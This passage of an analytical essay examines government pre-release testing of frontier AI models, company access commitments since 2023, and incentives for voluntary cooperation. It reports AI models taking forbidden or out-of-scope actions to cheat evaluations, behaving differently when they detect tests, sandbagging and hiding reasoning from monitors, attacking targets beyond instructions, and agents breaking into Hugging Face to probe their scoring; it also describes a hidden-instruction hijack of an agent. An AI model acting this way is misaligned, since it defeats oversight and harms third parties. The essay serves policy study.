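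Long tasks use up a testing window quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) reports that the median run on this network took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At the slower pace, one run would fill most of a two-day window, and 30 runs, one after another, would take about 53 days. Testers can run many copies at once if the developer allows them enough capacity. Money is a smaller obstacle, since 30 runs at the median cost of $429 would cost about $13,000.

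Testers also need time to check what happened in each run. UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. If testers are too rushed to read the transcripts, they may count a successful cheat as evidence of skill.

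Even a thorough test may not reflect the version customers receive. OpenAI said that UK AISI had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The 12 successes are good evidence of what the underlying model can do, but they provide no evidence of how well the released safeguards would stop a customer from using those capabilities.

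### When a model recognises a test

The calculations above assume that test runs are a fair sample of later use. That assumption fails if a model behaves better whenever it detects signs of a test. In that case, 300 clean runs show only how the model behaves in evaluations, and more runs would not correct the bias.

The 29.2% figure could also overstate the danger from GPT-6 Astra, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may do things that it would not do to a real target. UK AISI named this awareness of simulation as the test's main limitation, but judged it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. The October work on Mythos 5 casts doubt on the idea that the figure is too high, because that model did not stop when told its target was real. However, Mythos 5 comes from another company, and Astra may react differently.

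Tests that a capable model cannot recognise are difficult to build. In April 2026 UK AISI described placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

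OpenAI's findings suggest that reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a less dependable way to find out whether it suspects a test. The OpenAI system card reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being detected. OpenAI got these results largely by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. The company still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

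This strengthens the case for white-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internal numbers instead of relying on its written reasoning alone. UK AISI has been working on white-box methods since at least July 2025, and later that year it published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. UK AISI could use white-box methods on an unreleased model only if the developer shared more than the model's answers and reasoning.

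### Findings and fixes

In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quoted Kanishka Narayan describing UK AISI as working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used. The release also reports that UK AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak in one model generation and several hours in a later one, though they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers may have learned from the testers, but they also had their own reasons to improve their safeguards.

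The security fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 are better evidence that developers act on some findings. But NIST's summary does not show that those fixes came before a launch, since CAISI and UK AISI also test products that are already on sale.

Outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI's findings influenced the release of GPT-6 Astra, because they don't know when OpenAI first received them. UK AISI found before release that the model attacked targets outside its instructions, and OpenAI launched it with new monitoring for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI attributes that monitoring to its experience of using Astra internally and to the system it had already built for that purpose. UK AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

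## Which companies have given access since 2023

Between June 2023 and May 2024, the leading AI developers joined four public pledges on outside testing of their models. Only the first promised to give a government access to the models themselves. Critics have sometimes accused companies of breaking promises that are not quite in the texts.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, told London Tech Week that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer British researchers early access to new models for safety research (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). "Early" does not necessarily mean before release, though most listeners would have understood it that way.

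A month later seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a set of commitments to the White House. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised "internal and external red-teaming" and testing that drew on "independent domain experts". A company could keep that promise by hiring a private firm. They separately committed to "work toward information sharing" with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, which a company can do without letting any official use the model.

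The July commitments on testing also covered very few models. They applied only to models more powerful than any company had yet released, so a company slightly behind the leader was not obliged to test anything. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared each new model with the signatory's own most advanced one, so every signatory's best new model was covered, however far it was behind the leader's.

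At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a group of governments and ten companies or company divisions recognised the importance of collaborating on testing "the next generation" of models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". In a press notice, the UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from making companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. The statement may have been intended as such a move, but it does not oblige any company to hand over a model. The governments also described their role mainly in terms of models "developed within their countries", which for Britain excludes most of the models it wants to test.

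Sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories must assess risks before deployment and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

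UK AISI has no role of its own under the Seoul text in testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because their home government is the US government. It could take part as an independent evaluator or as a body the US government approved of. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess their models, so a company could comply by stating that no government had been involved.

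### The dispute of April 2024

According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given UK AISI the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley. If Politico was right about what UK AISI had received, the three companies had fallen short of what the British government expected. It is less clear whether they had broken a promise, because the published Bletchley statement contains no such agreement. That accusation has to rest on private assurances or on Sunak's announcement in June 2023.

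Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether, given these problems, the voluntary commitments were enough, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This was a weak answer on access, because the Seoul text commits companies to less than Sunak had announced a year earlier.

By the end of that year, Anthropic had certainly given UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and OpenAI had done the same with o1. These tests show that the institute did not need a new law to get access, but they can't settle who was right about April.

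### The record by company

The table below covers tests by the British and American bodies. Its two examples of models released before UK AISI had them come from press reports. Google told TIME in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to the institute, although similar American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

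A dash means that the sources in the last column name no such model, though there may have been one. Developers may report further tests in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, and NIST has not identified the unreleased models that CAISI evaluated.

| Company | Access agreement | Tested by a government before release | Released without such a test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
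| Google DeepMind | UK memorandum, December 2025; CAISI, May 2026 | — | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (UK AISI received it after release) | DSIT; Axios; TIME |
| OpenAI | CAISI, August 2024, since updated; UK memorandum, July 2025 | o1; GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 Astra | — | DSIT; Axios; UK AISI; ITPro; TRT Haber |
| Anthropic | CAISI, August 2024, since updated; UK memorandum, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its upgrade; Fable 5; Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (no British test, but American access) | DSIT; Axios; MeriTalk; UK AISI; Hansard; ITPro |
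| Microsoft | CAISI and UK AISI, May 2026 | — | — | Axios; Microsoft |
| Meta | None among those announced by CAISI up to May 2026 or published by DSIT | — | — | Axios; DSIT |
| xAI | CAISI, May 2026 | — | — | Axios |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | None among those announced by CAISI up to May 2026 or published by DSIT | — | — | Axios; DSIT |

Every model in the third column came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which were also the first developers to sign memoranda with the American institute. The other three American agreements followed 21 months later. A signed agreement is poor evidence that a government tested a company's models. For example, Anthropic had agreements with both governments when it left UK AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1.

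ITPro describes that as the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from testing before a release. If so, Anthropic's earlier record was better than the few models in the table suggest. But the same article dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April 2026, probably confusing it with Mythos Preview, so its account of Anthropic's history may be unreliable. The table leaves out Mythos Preview because the timing of its tests is unclear.

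Meta took part in all three multi-company pledges but appears in neither government's published list of partners. It may still have one of DSIT's unpublished agreements. TIME noted in August 2025 that xAI had issued no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. That is a failure of disclosure, but officials could have tested the model without the public knowing.

The British and American bodies have examined models from all three Chinese developers in the table, but CAISI examined DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models only after anyone could download them. The commitments Z.ai signed at Seoul do little to secure earlier access, because they refer to a company's home government, which for Z.ai is China's.

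### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a particular model began on 25 March 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available for free. It published nothing about safety testing that day. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual summary of such tests, when the model went into full production. But by then Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

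Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that critics believed Google had violated promises it made to the American government and at the Seoul summit. According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google told Fortune that it had run its own tests before release, but did not answer direct questions about UK AISI. PauseAI campaigns for binding rules on AI developers, so it is not a neutral judge of Google's conduct, though the press reports support its main dates.

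Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it published a fuller version with the results of specific evaluations, and said outside testers had taken part but did not name them. Google reported that the model had improved significantly at hacking and in other areas, but judged that it had not reached a dangerous level.

In July a member of Parliament asked how the government had assessed Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was talking to the major developers, including Google DeepMind (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). She also welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published. She did not say whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though UK AISI is part of her department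 and presumably knew when it had received the model.

PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on 29 August. News reports often described the signatories as 60 British lawmakers. The list in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 names, of whom 14 are members of the House of Commons. The rest are peers, bishops, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to do the following:

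- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests

Google rejected the accusation. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google made clear only in its answers to TIME that UK AISI had received the model after 25 March, so a reader of the spokesperson's statement alone could easily conclude that the institute had tested it before its public release. In those answers, Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

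The strength of the case against Google depends on which promise is applied. The Seoul text required Google to assess the model's risks before deployment, and Google says that it did. The text called for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so UK AISI's late start was not by itself a violation. The complaint about disclosure is more convincing. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved, but did so only after five months and repeated questions from journalists. It still has a partial defence, since the Seoul text sets no deadline and does not expressly require a separate explanation for each model.

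Google does worse when judged against Sunak's announcement of June 2023. If early access meant access before the public, Google DeepMind did not provide it for a model that PauseAI considers arguably the most capable any company had released at the time. Calling the release "experimental" made this easier. A developer that can describe a worldwide release as an experiment can also postpone any duties that begin at deployment, so the letter was right to make the definition its first demand.

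PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London, but that it was also concerned about other companies. The press coverage also mentions OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay as Google's first model card. It said it would publish none for GPT-4.1 because this was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These complaints were about what companies told the public and don't show whether any government had tested the models.

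### Studies that score the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

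The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with governments, which they earned by signing memoranda with the American institute. A company that signed and then supplied one model would therefore get the same credit as one that supplied every model.

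The method has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. A company that gave a government access in confidence scores nothing for it, because the study counts only published evidence. Some scores are also inflated, because the half of the companies that made no audio or image models received full marks on the four indicators about labelling AI-generated audio and images. These marks could account for almost 7 of the 53 percentage points in the average. The commitments are vague, so the researchers had to set many of the pass marks themselves.

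In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine also found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on red-teaming.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, which set out the dangers each company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The researchers, who work or have worked at the organisation SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%.

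The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and one of the study's authors was the lead author of the paper that supplied the criteria, so another group might have chosen an easier test. The study's comments on wording are more useful for judging access. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant decisions, so an outsider often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitment. The researchers also found that some companies weakened commitments in later versions without clear justification.

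Anthropic's scores of 80% in one study and 34% in the other are compatible because Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of action, while Stelling and colleagues graded written policy. Neither approach measures how often a company gives testers an unreleased model, and a company could ignore a framework that scores full marks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses one remedy, which is to have an outside reviewer check a company's conduct against its own framework. It warns that the result could be "highly open to interpretation" if the reviewer works from the commitments as written. One alternative, already common in finance, is to first turn the commitments into specific controls that a reviewer can check.

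### Why nobody can calculate a compliance rate

Public information is not enough to calculate a company's compliance rate, which is the number of models it submitted before release divided by the number it should have submitted. No government or company publishes a list of the models that should have gone to testers, and the number submitted is only partly public.

An outsider could not easily tell from a list of releases which models are covered, because the texts define them differently. The White House commitments of July 2023 cover models more powerful than any yet released, and the September version covers those more powerful than the company's own best. The Seoul text applies to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The American memoranda of 2024 refer to major new models. OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better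 than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. That would probably put GPT-4.1 outside both the September wording and the Seoul definition, but a rule that covered every major new model might well have included it.

A developer's compliance rate can depend heavily on which models it should have submitted. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year and gives a government access to three of them before release. If it should have submitted all ten, its rate is 30%. If it should have submitted only frontier models, and four of the ten qualify, including those three, its rate is 75%.

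The known cases are also a poor sample for estimating how often companies give access. Companies and government testers both have reasons to mention a test done before release, since it makes the company look responsible and the testers look useful, but usually nobody announces that no test took place. The late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing British test of Mythos 5.1 became public only through press reports. Some tests remain secret, which biases the sample in the other direction, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

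Better records would solve much of this. Wang and colleagues note that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments companies made to it, and they suggest that companies report what they have done six months after making a commitment. PauseAI demands the names of testers and the dates of their tests for every release. Publishing these would go further, because it would also show which models no government had tested, though someone other than the developer would still have to decide which models to include.

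Companies have repeatedly given government testers access to models before release, but not always. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave UK AISI models before release in both 2024 and 2026, and the number of companies with American agreements grew from two to five. There have been at least two exceptions, from different companies and 17 months apart. One was Mythos 5.1. When asked about the missing test, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release just a week earlier.

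## Why a company shares its model, and when it would stop

A developer that gives government testers access to an unreleased model gives up some control over a valuable product. No British or American law requires this, so the developer presumably expects to gain more than it loses. It will stop cooperating when it no longer expects that.

### Gains and costs

The most direct gain is skilled work that the company does not have to do itself. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the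 agent was using and impersonated the user on websites. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the example is stronger evidence of the testers' skill than of the value of testing before release.

Outside testing also makes a company's safety claims more believable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust as a reason for inviting outsiders, along with checking claims and finding blind spots. Outside testing can also improve a company's published safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, grades developers on safety, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers.

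A good reputation may help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that candidates may praise the practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. Amodei is also judging his own company's influence, so his account is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

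The value of official goodwill is harder to estimate. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied American environmental programmes, quote an assurance that one programme would neither spare members from normal enforcement nor subject non-members to special scrutiny. A later programme, Performance Track, openly rewarded members with less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits. Google DeepMind's memorandum with the British government is closer to the earlier programme, since it rules out any advantage in competitions for contracts. A company may still hope that officials who know and trust it will be more helpful with data centres or export rules.

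Finally, cooperation weakens the case for a law. Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* lists a lighter regulatory burden among the reasons companies make such agreements, while regulators get a cheaper and less confrontational way to protect the environment. According to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023 intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. But if voluntary commitments work well, legislators have less reason to replace them. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 about powers to stop a dangerous model, the minister could cite UK AISI's partnerships with developers.

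But the company also has to set up access, answer the testers' questions and perhaps prepare a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which takes up engineers' time when they are busy with a launch. Waiting for results may be a bigger drawback, especially if a rival is about to release something similar.

Developers also fear leaks. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what private evaluators could publish. But the same information may be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks.

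A company that shares its model also risks an unwelcome finding. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had relied on. Even a confidential finding can hurt a company, because if it releases a model after learning of a flaw, it will find it harder to plead ignorance when someone exploits that flaw.

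### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a company releases one model each period. Sharing the model with testers costs it c and brings benefits worth b. If b is at least as large as c, the company shares out of self-interest. If c is larger, it could save c − b each period by withdrawing.

Withdrawal may provoke a law. Let p be the probability that a law takes effect in the next period, and m the amount it then costs the company per period, including any compulsory testing. If the law does not come then, it never comes. The company gives the next period a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. A payment of 1 in every period is then worth 1/(1 − δ) if it starts now and δ/(1 − δ) if it starts next period, so:

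- withdrawing saves (c − b)/(1 − δ)
- withdrawing has an expected cost of pδm/(1 − δ)

The company keeps sharing if the saving is no larger than the expected cost. Both have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving:

c − b ≤ pδm

With c = 10, b = 4, m = 20 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 6 and the right side is 18p, so the company shares only if p is at least one-third. If competition makes delay more expensive and raises c to 16, p must be at least two-thirds. If no law is possible, the right side is zero and the company shares only when b ≥ c.

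This example is illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for any developer. The thresholds also depend heavily on how legislators behave. If they can pass the law in any period after a withdrawal, with probability p each time, the condition becomes c − b ≤ pδm/(1 − δ + δp), and a small p is enough to satisfy it. If instead a law could pass next period with probability q even when the company keeps sharing, the condition becomes (c − b)(1 − δq) ≤ (p − q)δm. The table uses q = 50% for that case.

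| Assumption about the law | Lowest p if c = 10 | Lowest p if c = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One chance, and only after a withdrawal | 33% | 67% |
| A new chance in every period after a withdrawal | 5% | 17% |
| One chance, but 50% likely even if the company keeps sharing | 68% | 87% |

The second row is encouraging for voluntary access, because a patient legislature can keep a company cooperating with only a modest threat of a law each year. The last row is less encouraging, because a company that expects a law whatever it does has little reason to cooperate to prevent one, though it may cooperate in the hope of influencing what the law says.

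The model also assumes that the company dislikes the law, which may be wrong. Voluntary testing delays only the company that agrees to it, while compulsory testing would delay its rivals too, so m could be smaller than c. This may be partly why some developers ask for legislation. Amodei has called for compulsory outside testing and an agency that can block releases, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Legislators can't put pressure on a company by threatening to pass a law it wants, though such a company would be embarrassed to refuse the same tests when they are voluntary.

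### What a threat can buy

Economists have studied a similar bargain between regulators and polluters. In a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled polluters that join a voluntary agreement because of a background threat of legislation. Such an agreement can benefit both sides by giving the polluter more flexibility and reducing administrative costs. Their journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), examines whether these agreements are good or bad for environmental protection, which depends partly on how strong the threat is and which side has more bargaining power.

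If a law would cost a polluter $20 million and has a one-in-four chance of passing, the polluter will accept a voluntary agreement only if it costs $5 million or less. When the threat of a law is weak, companies will therefore agree only to weak terms. This may be why the published AI agreements contain no minimum testing period and no right to delay a release.

A developer whose costs rise can give testers less without withdrawing from its agreement, for instance by opening the model for three days instead of three weeks or by refusing to supply a version with reduced safeguards. Either would save money and attract much less attention than an open withdrawal. Cooperation will therefore probably shrink before it ends, and outsiders might not notice because the detailed terms are secret.

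Because a law would apply to the whole industry, each company gains if the others' good behaviour prevents it, so each is tempted to leave the effort to them. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint pollution target or face a tax. They found that some firms still have an incentive to take part, even though the rest benefit without contributing.

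AI testing looks a little like this, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American testing body in 2024, well before most of their rivals. The important difference is that one factory can cut its emissions further to make up for another that does nothing, but thoroughly testing an OpenAI model doesn't reduce the dangers of another company's untested model.

### The chemical industry's experience

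The Responsible Care programme provides some of the best evidence on what companies do after making voluntary promises. The main trade association of American chemical manufacturers began it in October 1989, when public opinion of the industry had sunk, especially because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time researchers examined the programme.

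King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the programme improved their toxic emissions faster than other companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To measure how clean each company was for its type, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

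Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They are therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, and more confident that it did not help. They also found that companies with high emissions for their sector were more likely to belong. One explanation is that membership gave these companies some protection from criticism.

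Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Only the comparison with non-members shows why this decline, which a member could truthfully have cited, is not evidence that Responsible Care was working. The same caution applies when AI companies cite safer models as proof that voluntary testing works.

The study measured only emissions, while the codes also covered matters such as emergency planning and worker safety. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme may have helped indirectly, since non-members began to improve faster after 1990, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to them.

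In 2002 the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). This does not rebut the findings about the 1990s and, if anything, suggests that the industry had come to value outside checks. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme. He also argued that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need impartial checks.

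King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to inspect one another's safety. Joseph Rees had judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

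Voluntary AI testing falls between the chemical and nuclear cases. UK AISI and CAISI are expert outsiders, whereas chemical companies graded themselves. There are also few frontier developers, as there were few nuclear operators. But the testers have no equivalent of the commission, which could shut a plant, and AI developers compete fiercely. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions. AI testing has no comparable public record, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for longer.

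### Competition and Anthropic's change of policy

A change Anthropic made in February 2026 shows how competition can weaken a voluntary promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to match more capable models with stronger safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

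In the model, a close rival raises c, because a company with a one-month lead would lose its place if it paused for three months, while a company far ahead would still be first. Anthropic faced no legal penalty for the change, and its reputation seems to have survived. The Future of Life Institute again gave it the highest overall grade in July.

Anthropic had revised the policy before. In the 2023 version, the company promised to define its fourth safety level before releasing a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that it had released Claude 4 Opus, the first such model, without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, although these were less detailed than the original promise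 required.

Neither change withdrew a model from government testers. Both concerned rules that Anthropic had set for itself, which are separate from its arrangements with UK AISI and CAISI. UK AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch later in 2026. Pausing development is also a much greater burden than a few weeks of outside testing, so a company might abandon a commitment to pause but continue to allow testing. The February change is good evidence that a safety-minded developer will rewrite a voluntary promise when competition makes it hard to keep, but only indirect evidence about access.

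### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's August report found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

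Such an embarrassing incident makes companies more open because it changes several quantities in the model. Legislators become more likely to act, which raises p. Credibility also becomes more valuable when the public has lost trust, which raises b. Nash, who studied environmental codes in American industries, found that trade associations imposed them where citizens and government thought an industry lacked self-control, could not be trusted or was inherently unsafe.

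The damage also spreads to companies that were not involved. King and Lenox call an industry's shared public image a reputational commons, like a fishery or pasture that many people use and anyone can spoil. After Bhopal, most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

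In his essay of 12 September, he promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A matching promise makes it easier for each company to be open, because its main rival accepts the same burden. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

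Anthropic came fairly close to what it had promised. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remained off limits. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can insist on removing narrow categories of information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

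These terms apply only to METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Accenture could lose that business, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

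OpenAI offered less. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

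Critics said this was not the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which had been the first task on Amodei's list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over whom assessors may interview, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these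 relationships over time.

The critics are right that the first agreements fell short of the promise, but the reason is less clear. An incident creates pressure for openness, but it also makes openness riskier, because a company in court has good reason to worry about what outsiders might find and write down. This explanation is more likely than that OpenAI promised a lot under pressure and retreated as the pressure faded, since the pressure had not obviously faded. California sued the company at about the time of the November announcement, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

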